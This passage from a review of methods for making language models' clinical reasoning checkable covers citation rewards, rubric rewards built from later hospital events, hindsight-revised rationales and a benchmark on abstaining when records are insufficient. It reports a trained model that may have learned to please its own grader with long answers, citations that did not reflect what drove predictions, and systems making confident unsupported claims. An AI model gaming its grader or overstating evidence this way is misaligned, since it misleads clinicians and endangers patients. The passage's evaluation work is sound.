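In a pilot study, seven medical students gave EviGen's rationales an average rating of 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for a language model's ordinary explanations and 2.71 for the selected evidence alone. Six of the seven preferred EviGen. The students found it more informative than the ordinary explanations but harder to use. They couldn't see the patients' records and had to assume that the predictions and quotations were correct, so the study measured how much they liked the format. Li and colleagues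 warn that clinicians could place too much trust in a rationale that is fluent and well cited but wrong.

### Rewarding citations during training

EviGen checks quotations after the model has written them. *GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) instead makes citation part of reinforcement learning. Its model lists findings before it predicts death in hospital, a long stay or readmission. A program compares each finding with the events in the patient's record and gives more credit for unusual findings, so the model gains little by citing a blood test that almost everyone has.

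The share of findings without a match fell from 58% to 44%. A version trained without the evidence terms stayed at 58%, and both versions had nearly the same average ROC-AUC (about 0.866). The program matches words, so some of the remaining 44% may be genuine findings that the model paraphrased. Shin and Kim acknowledge that a match doesn't show that a finding is clinically correct or that the model relied on it.

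To test whether the model relied on the findings it cited, the researchers masked its stored representations of those findings and had it answer again. The answers changed about as much as when they masked the same number of uncited findings. Better citations made the explanations easier to check, but the test did not detect that the predictions depended more on the cited findings than on the uncited ones.

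Shin and Kim used label-conditioned rationales to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The prepared model had an average ROC-AUC of 0.658, compared with 0.873 for a version trained to answer directly. Nearly all of the prepared model's probabilities were below 2% or above 98%, similar to the extreme confidence Jang and colleagues observed in TRIAGE. Reinforcement learning, together with continued training on the correct answers, restored most of the lost accuracy.

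### Hiding the rest of the hospital stay

A citation check tests whether the evidence for a step exists, but a developer may also want to know whether the step led to a sensible decision. *CLR-voyance* checks this against what happened later in the patient's stay. It puts the events of each MIMIC-IV stay in order and splits them at a random point, usually near the middle. The model being trained sees only the events before the split, without the diagnosis codes.

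Another model, Qwen3-32B, sees both parts. It writes a question that a clinician could answer from the visible past, along with a reference answer that at least one later event supports. It then writes a rubric for that patient, with positive points for good features of an answer and negative points for dangerous ones. If the split came just before the invented patient's scan and the question was what to do next, the rubric might be:

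| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends a CT scan of the lung arteries | +8 |
| Names heart failure as a possible cause | +6 |
| Treats the low oxygen | +6 |
| Claims that the D-dimer rules out a clot | −6 |

Qwen3-32B also decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is

$$r = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion i and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. An answer that recommends the scan and mentions heart failure gets 14/20 = 0.70. One that names heart failure and treats the low oxygen, but claims that the D-dimer rules out a clot, gets 6/20 = 0.30.

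An outcome reward based on the discharge code would have given the second answer a higher score. The rubric can reward a decision that was reasonable at the time, because the hidden record includes the doctor's next action as well as the final diagnosis. This improves on keeping only the rationales that reach the recorded answer, but it depends on Qwen3-32B writing sensible criteria.

The developers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and this reward, then merged the trained model's weights with those of the original. They tested the merged model on 7,927 stays kept out of training.

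| Model | Rubric score |
|---|---|
| CLR-voyance-8B (trained and merged) | 84.91% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained but not merged | 77.95% |
| GPT-5 | 77.83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.74% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 75.28% |
| MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google | 66.66% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 51.24% |

The rubric reward added 2.7 points by itself, and merging added another 7. Surprisingly, most of the gain on the task the model was trained for came from merging, which was meant to restore general abilities the model had lost in training. The 84.91% therefore doesn't measure how much the model learned from the hidden future.

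The test favours the trained model in other ways. Qwen3-32B wrote the questions and rubrics and graded the answers in both training and testing, so the trained model may have learned to write answers that this grader scores highly. The trained model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, and its largest lead was in completeness. A longer answer can meet more of the positive criteria and loses points only if it triggers a negative one. On four other medical benchmarks, with 200 questions each, the trained model scored 1 to 5 points higher than the original Qwen3-8B.

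Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the reference answers instead lowered its score from about 75% to 52%. Qwen3-32B had written those answers, with reasoning, after seeing what later happened to the patients. The developers think Qwen3-8B narrowed its answers to imitate the short references. The same hidden events were thus more useful for grading the model's own answers than for writing answers for it to copy.

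### What the clinicians validated

Four board-certified physicians took part in the validation, two orthopaedic surgeons for spine cases and two family doctors for obesity cases. They reviewed rubrics for 230 cases from 101 patients and made 1,000 blinded comparisons between models. They judged 89% of the rubric criteria relevant and rejected only one question as irrelevant to the patient. This is good evidence that the method produces sensible questions, at least for these two groups of patients. The physicians did not review most of the rubrics used in training and testing.

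The surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B to GPT-5 in 85.6% of comparisons, while the family doctors preferred it in 48.0% (95% confidence interval 41% to 55%). Their comments help explain the difference. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers because missing something could be negligent, while the family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer unnecessary tests. A reward that favours completeness therefore suits the surgeons better.

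When the physicians graded the model's answers themselves, the automated grader, Qwen3-32B, agreed with them on 76.7% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.42. The physicians also noticed contaminated patient information in 16 obesity cases. The developers suggest that future versions be required to cite the patient's earlier record, which would add a citation check to the test against later events.

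### Using later events to revise a rationale

In *OncoCoT*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used later events to rewrite the reasoning itself. They collected 734 Chinese case reports on eight kinds of cancer and had a language model put the events of each case in order. For decisions about tests, diagnosis or treatment, the model wrote a question using only the earlier events. A reasoning model then wrote a rationale and an answer, also without seeing the later events.

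The reasoning model was then given the actual decision and the later events, and it revised its work at least once, until another language model judged the rationale and answer consistent with what had happened. This produced 2,320 question-and-answer pairs. Although the first draft came from forward generation, the model revised the final rationale knowing what had happened.

One case concerns a 33-year-old man with liver cancer and a long history of hepatitis B. After surgery, the laboratory found dead tissue in the tumour, and the question is what follow-up the doctor might consider. According to the published rationale, the dead tissue could result from poor oxygen supply or earlier treatment, but it doesn't rule out remaining cancer. The proposed follow-up is scans, blood tests and possibly more treatment.

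The later record includes a scan with no clear sign of cancer, but this doesn't show whether the plan was right, because a patient can stay well with or without extra treatment. The scan is also dated inconsistently, at two years after surgery in the example's text and three weeks after in its timeline. A clear scan at three weeks would be very weak evidence that the cancer was gone, so a wrong date could make a later event seem far more informative than it is.

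Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on different versions of the data. Each score is the average of precision, recall and accuracy, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 44.2 | 39.6 |
| Answers without reasoning | 30.1 | 41.8 | 41.3 |
| Rationales filtered by their answers | 33.2 | 43.9 | 46.4 |
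| Rationales revised with later events | 35.0 | 44.6 | 50.1 |

Revised rationales gave the best results on all three tasks, but they improved diagnosis by only 0.4 points over the untrained model. Treatment planning improved much more. These results support including reasoning in the training data, at least for treatment decisions. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning is medically sound, because the benchmark is a subset of OncoCoT and a language model scored agreement with the recorded decisions.

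### Why one later event is weak evidence

The quality of a decision doesn't always match its outcome. Suppose that before the invented patient's scan, one model estimates her chance of a clot at 20% and another estimates it at 1%. A common score for such forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 for a clot and 0 for no clot. Lower scores are better. The table compares the models on her alone and on 100 similar patients, 20 of whom have a clot.

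| Forecast | Invented patient (no clot) | Average for 100 similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0400 | 0.160 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.196 |

Her clear scan makes the overconfident model look better, but the larger group shows that 20% was the better estimate. A developer who revises each rationale to fit that patient's result would teach the model the wrong lesson. Later events are more informative when the model states a probability and the developer compares it with the outcomes of many similar patients.

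For treatment decisions, the record never shows how the alternative would have turned out, so the rubrics in *CLR-voyance* use what the staff did next as a guide, although staff can make mistakes. The developers also excluded stays followed by readmission or death within two years, in order to learn from successful care. The remaining stays may still include bad decisions. The exclusion would also remove the invented patient if her heart failure killed her 18 months later, even though scanning her had been sensible.

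### When the record can't settle the question

The invented patient's doctor remembers a swollen calf but never recorded it. A citation check would therefore reject it as a reason for the scan, and no later event could confirm that it had influenced her. If a model earns credit only for recorded reasons, it may learn to explain her decision by the D-dimer instead. The right response may be that the record doesn't show why she ordered the scan.

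*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognize when a record can't support an answer. The benchmark has 750 cases from MIMIC-IV, based on 25 types of question that clinicians helped develop. A model searches the patient's record and relevant guidelines, then answers "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". One question is whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. If nobody measured kidney function in that time, the correct answer is "lack of data". If the patient was already on long-term dialysis, the correct answer is "medically ambiguous" because the usual criteria don't apply.

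The 16 systems gave the correct answer in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When the correct answer was one of the two uncertain ones, they answered yes or no in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases. Every system made the opposite mistake, declining to decide when the record was sufficient, less often, at rates of 7.3% to 16.5%.

Training on recorded outcomes could encourage this habit, because an outcome reward penalizes careful answers such as the "uncertain" trace for the invented patient. But the benchmark didn't compare training methods, so it can't show where the habit came from.

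Its results also show that citing the record does not guarantee sound reasoning. Between 98.5% and 100% of the record identifiers that the systems cited were real, but the cited evidence supported only 87% to 97% of their individual claims. Most of the unsupported claims went beyond the evidence without contradicting it. Some correct answers relied on shortcuts that clinicians had prohibited, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. Not counting these answers as correct lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points.

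Three models applied the detailed criteria to each case, and the majority answer became the reference. Clinicians decided the 11 cases in which all three models disagreed. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with the reference in 64 of 70 cases, but they worked from the models' reports, not directly from the patients' records. GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy, was also one of the three models and judged the systems' reasoning. Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little, though every system tended to answer too readily.

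One case concerns a patient with liver disease, confusion and fluid in the abdomen. An infection of the fluid could have caused the confusion, but nobody had sampled the fluid, so the reference answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, and seven of them claimed that infection had been ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol identified an important test as missing but still answered no. The three systems that gave the correct answer met none of the clinicians' criteria for a sound investigation, and one of them stated 95% confidence.
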